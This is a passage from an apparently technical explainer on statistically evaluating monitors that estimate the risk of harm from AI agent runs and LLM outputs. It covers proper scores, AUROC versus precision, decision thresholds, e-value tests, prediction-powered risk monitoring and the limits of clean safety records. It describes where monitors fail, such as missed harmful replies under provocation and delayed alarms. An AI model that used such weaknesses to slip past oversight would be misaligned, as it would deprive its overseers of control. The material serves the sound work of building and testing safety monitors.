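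In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, a monitor rates 900 at 0.01, and 9 of these end in harm. It rates the other 100 at 0.5, and 20 of these end in harm. The overall rate of harm is 0.029. The low estimate matches the observed rate exactly and the high one is far too high, so reliability is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.009. Resolution is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.029)² + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.029)² = 0.00325.

| | Monitor | Monitor with 0.5 changed to 0.2 | Constant 0.029 |
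|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.00900 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.00325 | 0.00325 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.02816 | 0.02816 | 0.02816 |
| Brier score | 0.03391 | 0.02491 | 0.02816 |

The monitor scores worse than a constant forecast that ignores the runs. Yet it separates risky runs from safe ones well: a run in its high group is 20 times as likely to end in harm as one in its low group. Changing a single number fixes the poor score. A team that looked only at the total score might have discarded a useful monitor.

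In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert shows that reliability and resolution are differences between scores. Reliability is how much the score improves when the observed frequencies replace the estimates, and resolution is how much better those recalibrated estimates score than the constant estimate. This works for any score and any method of recalibration.

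It also avoids a problem with continuous estimates. If every run has a different estimate, each group contains one run and its frequency is 0 or 1. The recalibrated estimates then match the outcomes perfectly, and even random numbers appear to have the highest possible resolution. Sorting the estimates into bins also avoids this, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score, whereas they do with isotonic or logistic recalibration.

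### Skill scores and comparisons between datasets

A *skill score* expresses the improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − score / reference score

With the constant 0.029 as the reference, the monitor's skill is −20% before the correction and 12% after it.

Brier scores from different datasets are easy to misread without a reference forecast for each. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that even perfect probabilities do not score zero. Perfect estimates score 0.09 on average if every case has a true risk of 10%, and 0.16 if every case has a true risk of 20%. That difference of 0.07 is seven times the 0.01 added by getting every estimate wrong by ten percentage points. The NEXUS plan monitor had a Brier score of 0.041 on a benchmark where four plans in five were unsafe. A constant forecast would have scored 0.157 on that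 benchmark, so the monitor's skill was about 74%, even though its score was about 20 times that of the useless constant forecast in the invented deployment.

Siegert recommends using as the reference the best forecast that would be easily available without the estimator, which is often better than the overall base rate. He scored predictions of European summer temperatures with a measure similar to the Brier score. Their resolution was 0.079 kelvin relative to the long-term distribution but only 0.043 kelvin relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. An operator who already knows that bulk-editing tools are dangerous should likewise compare a monitor's risk estimates with the past harm rate for each tool.

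### AUROC and the precision–recall curve

Many studies of AI monitors report only how well the estimates rank the runs. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the 1,000-run example, AUROC is 0.80 with either set of estimates, because changing the estimates of 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the order of the runs unchanged.

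A monitor of rare harms can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. The four-level monitor in the deployment of 100,000 runs has an AUROC of 0.94, but when it raises an alarm at 2%, only 160 of its 2,156 alarms are on harmful runs. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 7.4%. The false-alarm rate is still low because it is the 1,996 false alarms divided by all 99,800 harmless runs.

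If recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 2%, precision depends entirely on how common harm is:

| Runs that end in harm | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.02% | 0.8% |

AUROC could be identical in all four rows, so a high value on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs is weak evidence of how reliable the alarms will be in deployment. AUROC also doesn't account for when in a run the estimate rose.

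The *precision–recall curve* plots precision against recall. The area under it, *AUPRC*, depends on the base rate, unlike AUROC. The four-level monitor has an AUPRC of about 0.15, which is much lower than its AUROC of 0.94 but well above the 0.002 or so that random estimates would get.

Researchers often recommend AUPRC whenever one outcome is rare. *As easy as APC* (2021), a paper on learning from time series, gives this advice. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that AUROC and AUPRC differ mainly in which ranking errors they weight most. Suppose only two runs are harmful, and a monitor ranks them 2nd and 101st. Moving either one up a single place improves AUROC by the same amount. However, moving the first from 2nd to 1st raises precision at that rank from 1/2 to 1 and adds 0.25 to AUPRC, while moving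 the other from 101st to 100th adds only 0.0001.

This emphasis on the top of the list makes sense if false alarms are a serious problem. If missed harms are much worse, the harmful runs near the bottom matter more, but they have little effect on AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is more common. In simulations where the outcome occurred in 5% of one group and 1% of another, choosing models by AUPRC improved ranking in the 5% group and, in one version, worsened it in the 1% group. Their tests on real data gave mixed results when the groups' base rates were similar, and agreed better with the theory when the rates differed more. A company that selected monitors by AUPRC could therefore neglect a type of task in which harm is rare but severe.

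Their argument is about choosing between models. To gauge workload, an operator still needs precision and recall at the threshold in use, because AUROC does not describe workload well.

### When to intervene

Suppose that pausing a run for review costs C and prevents a loss of L if the run would have ended in harm. Pausing pays on average when pL is greater than C, so the operator should intervene when

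p > C/L

The *cost-loss rule* is to intervene when the probability of harm exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the intervention and L is the loss it can avoid. If a review costs $20 and prevents a loss of $1,000, the threshold is 2%. If the review prevents only half of the harms, L falls to $500 and the threshold rises to 4%.

The rule shows who would benefit from the monitor in the 1,000-run example. The table gives the total cost of reviews and remaining harms, assuming that each harm causes an avoidable loss of $1,000 and that reviews always work.

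| Cost of a review | Threshold | Monitor | Monitor with 0.5 changed to 0.2 | Constant 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2% | $11,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 | 10% | $19,000 | $19,000 | $29,000 |
| $300 | 30% | $39,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| $600 | 60% | $29,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |

At a threshold of 2%, the constant forecast leads the operator to review every run, while the monitor selects 100 runs that contain 20 of the 29 harms. The monitor's estimate of 50% for these runs is too high, but it doesn't change the operator's decision because the actual rate of 20% is also above the threshold. The error matters only for operators with thresholds between 20% and 50%, who review runs they should have let continue.

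### A proper score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score averages losses over operators whose ratio θ = C/L is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where C is the cost of intervening and L is the loss from harm. Each operator intervenes when the estimated risk p exceeds θ. Losses are measured as a fraction of L, relative to an operator with perfect foresight. A needless intervention costs θ, and a missed harm costs 1 − θ because an operator with perfect foresight would still have had to intervene. If no harm occurs, operators with θ below p intervene needlessly, and integrating their losses gives p²/2. If harm occurs, operators with θ above p miss it, and integrating their losses gives (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these results gives the Brier score for a single estimate.

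Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of losses over the possible thresholds, and proper scores differ only in the weights. This result goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989), and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out the general version. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold θ the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50%.

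Two proper scores can therefore rank the same estimators differently. The monitor does better than the constant forecast at thresholds between 1% and 20%, worse between 20% and 50%, and equally well elsewhere. The constant forecast has the better Brier score, but the monitor has the better logarithmic score, at 0.120 against 0.131. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each estimator's average loss against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one estimator's curve is never above the other's, it does at least as well under every proper score. The corrected monitor meets this condition against the constant forecast, but the original monitor does not.

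### Decision curves

An operator whose threshold is 2% has little reason to care about losses at 40%. *Decision curve analysis*, which comes from medicine, shows the value of acting on a forecast at each threshold separately. It plots the *net benefit*:

net benefit = share of runs correctly flagged − share falsely flagged × θ/(1 − θ)

The factor θ/(1 − θ) sets how much each false alarm counts against a prevented harm. At a threshold of 2%, preventing one harm offsets 49 false alarms. The monitor's net benefit is then 0.020 − 0.080 × 0.0204 = 0.0184, equivalent to catching 18.4 harms per 1,000 runs with no false alarms. Flagging every run gives 0.0092, and flagging none gives zero. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor's net benefit is −0.014, so the operator would do better to ignore it. Decision curves mainly add this comparison with flagging every run or none, which shows whether the monitor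 is worth using.

Operators often know their threshold only roughly. For them, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Brier score that averages losses over a chosen range of thresholds. For thresholds between 1% and 5%, the monitor's average loss relative to perfect foresight is equivalent to 11.1 avoidable harms per 1,000 runs, compared with 23.6 for the constant forecast. The full Brier score ranks the two in the opposite order.

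The same reversal occurred in real data on breast cancer risk. Published thresholds for preventive treatment range from 1.66% to 3%, and Flores and colleagues adapted one model to a threshold of 2%. Its Brier score, which averages loss over all thresholds, was much worse than its competitors' (0.0415 against 0.0263), but it had the lowest average loss of the models compared between 1.66% and 3%.

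Researchers rarely evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. Measuring accuracy amounts to using a threshold of 50%, at which a false alarm counts as much as a missed harm. In the invented deployment, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate.

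The cost-loss rule assumes that reviewing one run leaves enough capacity to review the others. If a team can review only 500 runs a day, its threshold depends on the other runs' estimates. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures here, such as precision or recall among the 500 highest estimates.

### Scoring an estimate of expected harm

Some estimators output an expected loss in dollars instead of a probability. Under the cost-loss rule, the operator should still intervene when the expected avoidable loss exceeds the cost of intervening. But the evaluator has to choose a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for reporting the mean loss.

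Average squared error is lowest when the estimate equals the mean loss, while average absolute error is lowest at the median. Suppose 99 runs lose nothing and one loses $1,000, for a mean loss of $10. Estimating $0 for every run gives an average absolute error of $10, while the correct estimate of $10 gives $19.80. Squared error ranks the correct estimate higher, with an average of 9,900 against 10,000 for the estimate of $0. Whenever fewer than half of all runs cause a loss, absolute error favours an estimator that always outputs zero. Businesses also widely use percentage error, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011), but it can't be used here because it divides by the actual loss, which is zero for most runs.

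Squared error has a weakness of its own, which is that a few huge losses can decide the result. A $1 million loss after an estimate of $10,000 counts as much as a million runs that each lost $1,000 after an estimate of $10. Ehm and colleagues list alternatives that also lead to the mean. One of them, for an estimate x above zero and an actual loss y, is

y ln(y/x) − (y − x)

which equals x when there is no loss. With this score, the $1 million loss counts as much as a thousand of the smaller ones. Neither score shows how bad the worst runs may be, so the evaluator needs a separate measure of extreme losses.

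### The forecaster's dilemma

After a serious incident, people often ask whether the monitor predicted it. But if an evaluator scores only the runs that ended in harm, an estimator that gives every run a risk of 100% gets the best possible score. In the 1,000-run example, the monitor's Brier score on the 29 harmful runs is 0.48. Correcting its estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 worsens that score to 0.75, even though it improves the score over all runs.

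Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and demonstrated it in a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The effect is strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. When the available information was good enough, the first forecaster had the lower error even on the extreme cases.

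*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating cases by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation, even if nobody tries to exploit it. The corrected monitor gave the 29 harmful runs an average risk of 14%. Someone reviewing only those runs might call that far too low, but the monitor is perfectly calibrated. Recall also counts only harmful runs, so a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 100%.

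Giving harmful runs extra weight is a milder form of the same mistake. If each harm counts ten times in the Brier score, the estimate with the best expected score for a run with a true risk of 1% is 9.2%. Lerch and colleagues explain that any weight that depends on the outcome makes a proper score improper.

An evaluator who cares most about dangerous runs can select those with high risk estimates, which are known beforehand, or put extra weight on thresholds instead of outcomes, as the restricted Brier score does. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, such weighted scores again ranked the good forecaster above the extremist, but they were not clearly better than ordinary scores. In tests where one of two competing forecasts was exactly right, the ordinary logarithmic score generally identified it at least as often as the weighted scores did.

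## Estimates that are revised while the system runs

Calibration checks and scoring rules compare one estimate with one outcome, but a monitor that updates after each of 50 steps produces 50 estimates for a run with only one outcome. The extra estimates allow a new check, because successive estimates of the same event must be consistent with one another. They also allow new mistakes, such as counting one outcome 50 times or testing so often that a good estimator eventually fails.

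### How much the estimates should move

Suppose every estimate in a run refers to the same event, such as the agent deleting customer records before the run ends. If the estimator is correct, the information available at each step gives no reason to expect the next estimate to be higher or lower on average. If the current estimate is 10% but the next one is expected to average 15%, the current estimate should already be 15%. Mathematicians call a sequence without such predictable drift a *martingale*.

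The rule applies to the average revision, not the typical one. If danger is spread evenly over a run, each harmless step slightly lowers the estimated risk, while harm raises it to 100%. The estimates therefore fall steadily in most runs, and large jumps in a few runs offset those falls on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this rule that works without knowing what evidence the estimator saw. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared revisions. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a correct estimator, the expected movement between any two moments equals the expected fall in uncertainty. With p for the current estimate and p′ for the next one, the proof is one line of algebra:

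(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is the movement in one step minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side is zero on average because 2p − 1 is already known and p − p′ is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at each step, and adding up the steps gives the same equality for the whole run. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over a complete run is p(1 − p), where p is the starting estimate.

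From a starting estimate of 0.10, the average movement should therefore be 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Here is a correct estimator that first moves to 0.40 in a quarter of runs and to 0 in the rest:

| Estimates | Share of runs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0 | 75% | 0.01 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 1 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.09 |

A run with the estimates 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40, 0 has a movement of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.43, nearly five times the expected average. One such run does not show that the estimator is wrong. Since movement is never negative, an average of 0.09 still allows up to 21% of runs to move 0.43 or more, and a tenth of the runs in the table do. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single run starting at 0.10 would have to move more than 1.64 to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the estimator is correct.

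An average movement of 0.43 over many runs, however, would show that the revisions are predictable. Augenblick and Rabin also prove an upper limit on the variance of movement, which implies a standard deviation of at most 0.36 here. Over 100 independent runs, chance would rarely shift the average by more than 0.07. If most runs looked like the one above, an operator could expect the estimate to rise from 0.10 and fall from 0.40.

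Too much movement suggests that the estimator overreacts to new evidence or discards old evidence, while too little suggests that it reacts too weakly. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement in the predictions of more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events. A seemingly well-designed algorithm that estimated the chance of winning baseball games during play also failed the test, because its estimates moved slightly too little.

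The test has several limits:

- Random noise adds movement. If a language model's risk ratings vary randomly around the correct value with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each revision adds 0.005 on average. Twenty revisions add 0.10, more than the 0.09 expected from real evidence. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that noise this large may itself be a fault worth detecting.
- Rare harms produce little movement. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the usual normal approximation only if the movements in the data add up to at least 3. A run that starts at 0.2% has an expected movement of 0.002, so this takes about 1,500 runs.
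- An estimator that ignores evidence can pass. The constant estimate of 0.2% does, provided that 0.2% of runs end in harm.
- An expected loss in dollars has no natural scale. Its expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance of the loss, so the estimator has to report that variance too. Without it, or a known limit on the loss, no amount of movement is suspicious.

The test also fails for a *rolling horizon*, such as "harm within the next three steps", because each estimate refers to a different event. Suppose an agent will certainly run a risky command at step 10, with a 5% chance of harm, and every other step is safe. The correct three-step estimate is 0% after step 6 and 5% after step 7, when the window first includes the command. This rise is predictable even though both estimates are correct. An estimate for the whole run would be 5% from the start. To use the movement test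 on a monitor with a rolling horizon, an evaluator therefore needs the monitor to also estimate the risk of a fixed event, such as harm by step 30.

### Scoring at fixed moments

An evaluator who uses the Brier score or any other scoring rule has to choose which of the 50 estimates to score. Scoring the last estimate before the outcome makes almost any monitor look good, since the harm may be obvious by then. Scoring the highest estimate makes a correct monitor appear to overestimate risk. In the table above, the highest estimate before the outcome averages 0.175, but only 10% of runs end in harm.

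It is better to fix the scoring times in advance, for instance after steps 5, 10 and 20, and to score every run still in progress at each one. Times such as "halfway through the run" or "three steps before the harm" depend on information nobody had at that point. Choosing times by distance from the harm also selects runs by their outcome, which creates the forecaster's dilemma again.

Scores from different moments are not directly comparable, because short runs end earlier and leave a different set of runs to score. Suppose that 1,000 runs are in progress after step 5 and 3% of them will end in harm. After step 20, 200 are still in progress, and 10% of these will end in harm. A constant forecast of the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.029 at step 5 and 0.090 at step 20. If the monitor's Brier score rises from 0.025 to 0.060, its skill relative to that forecast improves from 14% to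 33%, even though higher Brier scores are worse.

### Runs that end before the outcome is known

Users cancel tasks, operators pause them, and some runs are still going when the evaluator collects the data. Counting these unfinished runs as harmless makes harm look too rare. Leaving them out is safe only if the reason they didn't finish is unrelated to their risk.

In this invented example, users cancel most of the runs in which they see an error message:

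| | Runs | Would end in harm if completed | Completed | Harms among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 500 | 90 | 150 | 27 |
| No error message | 500 | 10 | 450 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 36 |

The true risk is 10%, but only 6% of the completed runs end in harm. Counting the cancelled runs as harmless would give 3.6%. Statisticians correct for the cancelled runs by weighting each completed run by the inverse of its chance of completion. The 150 completed runs with an error message represent 500 runs, so each counts 3.33 times, and each of the other 450 counts 1.11 times. The weighted number of harms is 27 × 3.33 + 9 × 1.11 = 100, or 10% of the 1,000 runs. The same weights work for Brier or logarithmic penalties.

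This correction assumes that, within each group, users were as likely to cancel a harmful run as a harmless one. It also requires some completed runs in every group, so if the operator stops every run that raises an alarm, weighting cannot recover what would have happened in those runs.

The movement test can use unfinished runs directly, since it applies between any two moments. The evaluator compares the movement up to the last estimate with the fall in uncertainty up to that point. This works if users decide to cancel based on information the monitor already has. If they notice damage and cancel before the monitor updates its estimate, the largest upward revisions will be missing from the data.

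### Many estimates, one outcome

Suppose an evaluator pools 50 estimates from each of 100 runs and treats them as 5,000 data points. All 50 estimates from a run share its outcome. If they hardly change during the run, they contain about as much information as a single estimate, and the real margin of error is about seven times the calculated one. Pooling also gives a 200-step run 40 times the weight of a five-step run.

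Rolling horizons create a similar overlap within a run. A harm at step 10 falls within the three-step windows that begin after steps 7, 8 and 9, so one event counts as three correct or three failed predictions. Evaluators usually address this by treating each run as a single unit. To get a margin of error, they repeatedly draw whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time.

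Estimates that cover only the next action are an exception. Their windows do not overlap, and a correct estimator already accounts for earlier steps, so its errors at different steps are uncorrelated, even within one run.

### Predicting the next software failure

Software engineers worked with sequences of this kind long before AI agents existed. They recorded the times between a program's failures and, after each failure, used models to predict how long the program would run until the next. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Littlewood (2025) recalls the two main tools that he and his colleagues published for checking these predictions, the u-plot and the prequential likelihood.

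A *u-plot* shows whether a model's predictions are systematically too optimistic or pessimistic. For each actual failure, the evaluator calculates u, the probability that the model had given to a failure by that time. If a model predicts exponentially distributed times with a mean of 100 hours and the program fails after 20 hours, u is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18. For a correct model, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a plot of their cumulative share follows the diagonal. If the true mean is only 50 hours, 75% of failures occur before the model's median of 69 hours, so the curve is well above the diagonal.

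The curve can also correct the next prediction. If 75% of past failures had a u below 0.5, the engineer changes the model's next "50% chance of failure within 69 hours" to 75%. The engineer repeats this recalibration after each failure, using only earlier outcomes, so the corrected predictions are still forecasts and can also be tested. But a u-plot ignores the order of the failures, so a model that is too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later may still appear accurate.

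Evaluators can compare competing models by their *prequential likelihood*, which is the product of the probabilities, or probability densities, that a model assigned to each actual outcome just before it occurred. "Prequential" is Dawid's combination of "predictive" and "sequential". According to *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023), he argued that forecasts should be judged only by how well they predict what happened, not by outcomes that might have occurred.

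Suppose two monitors estimate the probability that each of three actions will cause harm, and only the third does. Monitor A gives 5%, 10% and 40%, and monitor B gives 2%, 2% and 5%. The prequential likelihood is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342 for A and 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.048 for B. The ratio of about 7 favours A. The negative logarithm of a prequential likelihood is the sum of the logarithmic scores, so ranking the monitors by average logarithmic score gives the same result.

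A researcher had found many papers that fitted models to past failures but none that compared predicted with actual times to the next failure. Littlewood replied that methods for making this comparison were about forty years old, but agreed that published data remain scarce. He also thought that newer models had brought only very minor gains in accuracy. AI monitors are also harder to evaluate this way if harms are rare, because each failure adds only one point to a u-plot.

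### Tests that stay valid under repeated checking

A company that monitors its estimator will want to test it every day rather than once at the end of the year. But an ordinary test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. Running it ten times at even intervals on accumulating data raises the chance of rejecting a correct estimator at least once to about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

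An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Because this bound holds across all runs together, the evaluator can check after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

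Suppose a monitor rates each run's risk at 1%, and the evaluator suspects that the real figure is 2%. After each run, the evaluator multiplies the e-value by the probability of the outcome at 2% divided by its probability at 1%:

- harm: 0.02/0.01 = 2
- no harm: 0.98/0.99 = 0.990

Suppose a monitor estimates a 1% chance of harm per run, and an evaluator bets that the chance is 2%. The evaluator starts with an e-value of 1, doubles it after each harmful run, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 (about 0.990) after each harmless one. If the monitor is right, the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. After 300 runs with six harms, the e-value is 3.2 and the evaluator keeps collecting data. With nine harms it is about 27, which is above the threshold of 20 for rejecting the monitor's estimate at the 5% level. The e-value is a ratio of two prequential likelihoods.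 The test remains valid if the monitor's estimate changes from run to run, as long as the evaluator fixes each bet before seeing the outcome.

For the same error rate, a test that can be stopped at any time usually needs more data than one with a sample size fixed in advance.

### Monitoring a deployed model with few true labels

The e-value example assumes that somebody finds out how every run ended. The method of Zhang and colleagues, *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, needs true labels for only a few cases. It tests whether a deployed model's average loss to date, the *running risk*, has risen above its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance. It works as follows:

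1. Before deployment, the operator measures the model's loss under normal conditions and calculates an upper bound on its true value.
2. At each time step, people label a small random sample of the model's outputs, and a second model labels a larger one.
3. The monitor estimates the loss from the second model's labels and corrects it using the cases that have both kinds of label.
4. From all the estimates so far, the monitor calculates a lower bound on the running risk. This bound is built to hold at every time step at once.
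5. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before deployment plus the tolerance.

As an invented example of the correction, suppose a second model judges 6% of 1,500 answers to be wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 10 wrong, while the second model judges 7 of the same 100 to be wrong. The model's error rate for those 100 answers is three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 6% + (10% − 7%) = 9%. This estimate is right on average, even if the second model is bad, as long as both sets of answers are random samples from the same time step. The correction would be wrong if people only checked answers that looked suspicious.

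The second model can make the estimate more precise or add noise, depending on how good it is, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both of its error rates (6% and 7% in the example) by a weight η. When η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels and is 10%. The monitor sets η based on how closely the second model's past verdicts followed the true ones. It must not use current data, because that could bias the estimate.

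If the running risk never exceeds the permitted level, the chance of ever raising an alarm is guaranteed to be at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. Zhang and colleagues set this sum at 25% in most of their experiments. False alarms in up to one in four deployments are a lot if each alarm means retraining the model, but a stricter limit would delay detection.

Even with this generous limit, the alarms came late. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 the researchers added questions that were too hard for it. The running risk crossed the permitted level at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with only human labels at about step 530. Each step used one human label and 15 unlabelled answers, so the delay of about 220 steps used about 220 human labels and 3,300 unlabelled answers.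 In an image-recognition test, the delay was about 160 steps, compared with 200 for human labels alone, and a method without new labels never raised an alarm. The alarm came earlier with a better second model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small Qwen model.

Part of the delay comes from the running average, which responds more slowly to a sudden failure the longer the model has worked well. Suppose a model has a normal loss of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage points, and its loss suddenly rises to 30%. If this happens after 1,000 normal steps, the running risk takes another 333 steps to reach 15%. After 10,000 normal steps, it takes 3,333. Knowing every loss exactly would not shorten this delay. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration and contrast it with tests for a breach at a single moment.

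### Stopping a single answer in time

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, repeatedly checks one output at a time. After each step of a language model's answer, a second model, the verifier, scores how safe or correct the answer looks. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold.

The method sets the threshold from labelled examples by counting how many safe answers would raise an alarm at *any* step, so it already allows for repeated checks. With 99 safe examples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the basic version picks the highest threshold that flags no more than four of them. It adds one imaginary false alarm to allow for the small sample, so four out of 99 is treated as five out of 100. The false-alarm rate on new answers is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of examples. A stricter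 version keeps the rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of such sets.

They compared these thresholds with a method based on e-values from Sadhuka and colleagues' *E-valuator* (2025). At each step, this method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed answer than in a successful one. If this ratio were known exactly, it would be an e-value, and raising an alarm when it reached 20 would limit false alarms to 5%. But the method has to learn the ratio from examples, which weakens the guarantee. On solutions to mathematics problems by the small model Mistral-7B, it exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which also uses successful examples to set its alarm level, stayed within both targets.

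On the mathematics problems, the simple thresholds were competitive with the e-value methods at catching wrong solutions, and they raised alarms earlier, after about half of the steps. Schirmer and colleagues average the time to alarm only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. A monitor that misses late-appearing errors therefore seems faster, so the comparison somewhat overstates the thresholds' speed advantage.

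The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistical method. A verifier trained to detect harmful text word by word caught nearly all harmful answers in the data it was trained for. A general-purpose verifier caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. For the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the language model's own word probabilities, which require almost no computation. At a false-alarm target of 30%, this reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

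An operator can instead set the threshold to limit the share of harmful answers that the monitor misses, but this causes more false alarms. The e-value methods do not guarantee such a limit. Whichever error the operator limits, the limit holds only while new answers resemble the labelled examples, and only on average over all answers. Longer answers give the score more chances to fall below the threshold, so a monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% may interrupt far more than 5% of long, harmless answers.

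## Rare harms, missing labels and how little a clean record proves

Every check described so far compares estimates with recorded harms, but evaluators often have very few harms to compare. In the invented deployment, 0.2% of runs end in harm. A pilot of 500 runs would have a 37% chance (0.998^500) of containing no harm, and the company might then conclude that its agent is safe.

### The rule of three

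Suppose n independent runs each have the same probability p of harm. The chance that none of them ends in harm is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any rate at which such a record would have less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains possible therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

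The limit means that a system with a rate of 0.1% or more would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate is close to 0.1%, or that it has a 95% probability of being lower. A single harm in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the company would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further harm, to bring it back to 0.1%.

The limit depends on whether the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 300 tasks repeated ten times, and repeats always end the same way, the company has only 300 observations and the limit is 1%.

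### Littlewood and Strigini on ultra-high dependability

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. This limit is less extreme than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

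Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believed before the test. If the observer begins in a certain kind of complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀ this is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. If a company knows only that its agent has completed 3,000 clean runs, it should put the chance of getting through the next 100,000 without harm at 3,000/103,000, or about 3%.

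An observer with good reasons for confidence can claim more than a clean record alone supports, but the claim then rests almost entirely on those reasons. In one published example, an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Running several independently written versions of a program also helps less than it would if they failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A company that multiplies two monitors' miss rates to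 get their combined miss rate is wrongly assuming the same independence.

A clean record also covers only one version of a system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, so confidence in a fix requires further operation without failure. AI developers replace their models often, and the old record is evidence about a new model only as far as someone can argue that the two are similar.

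### What driverless mileage can establish

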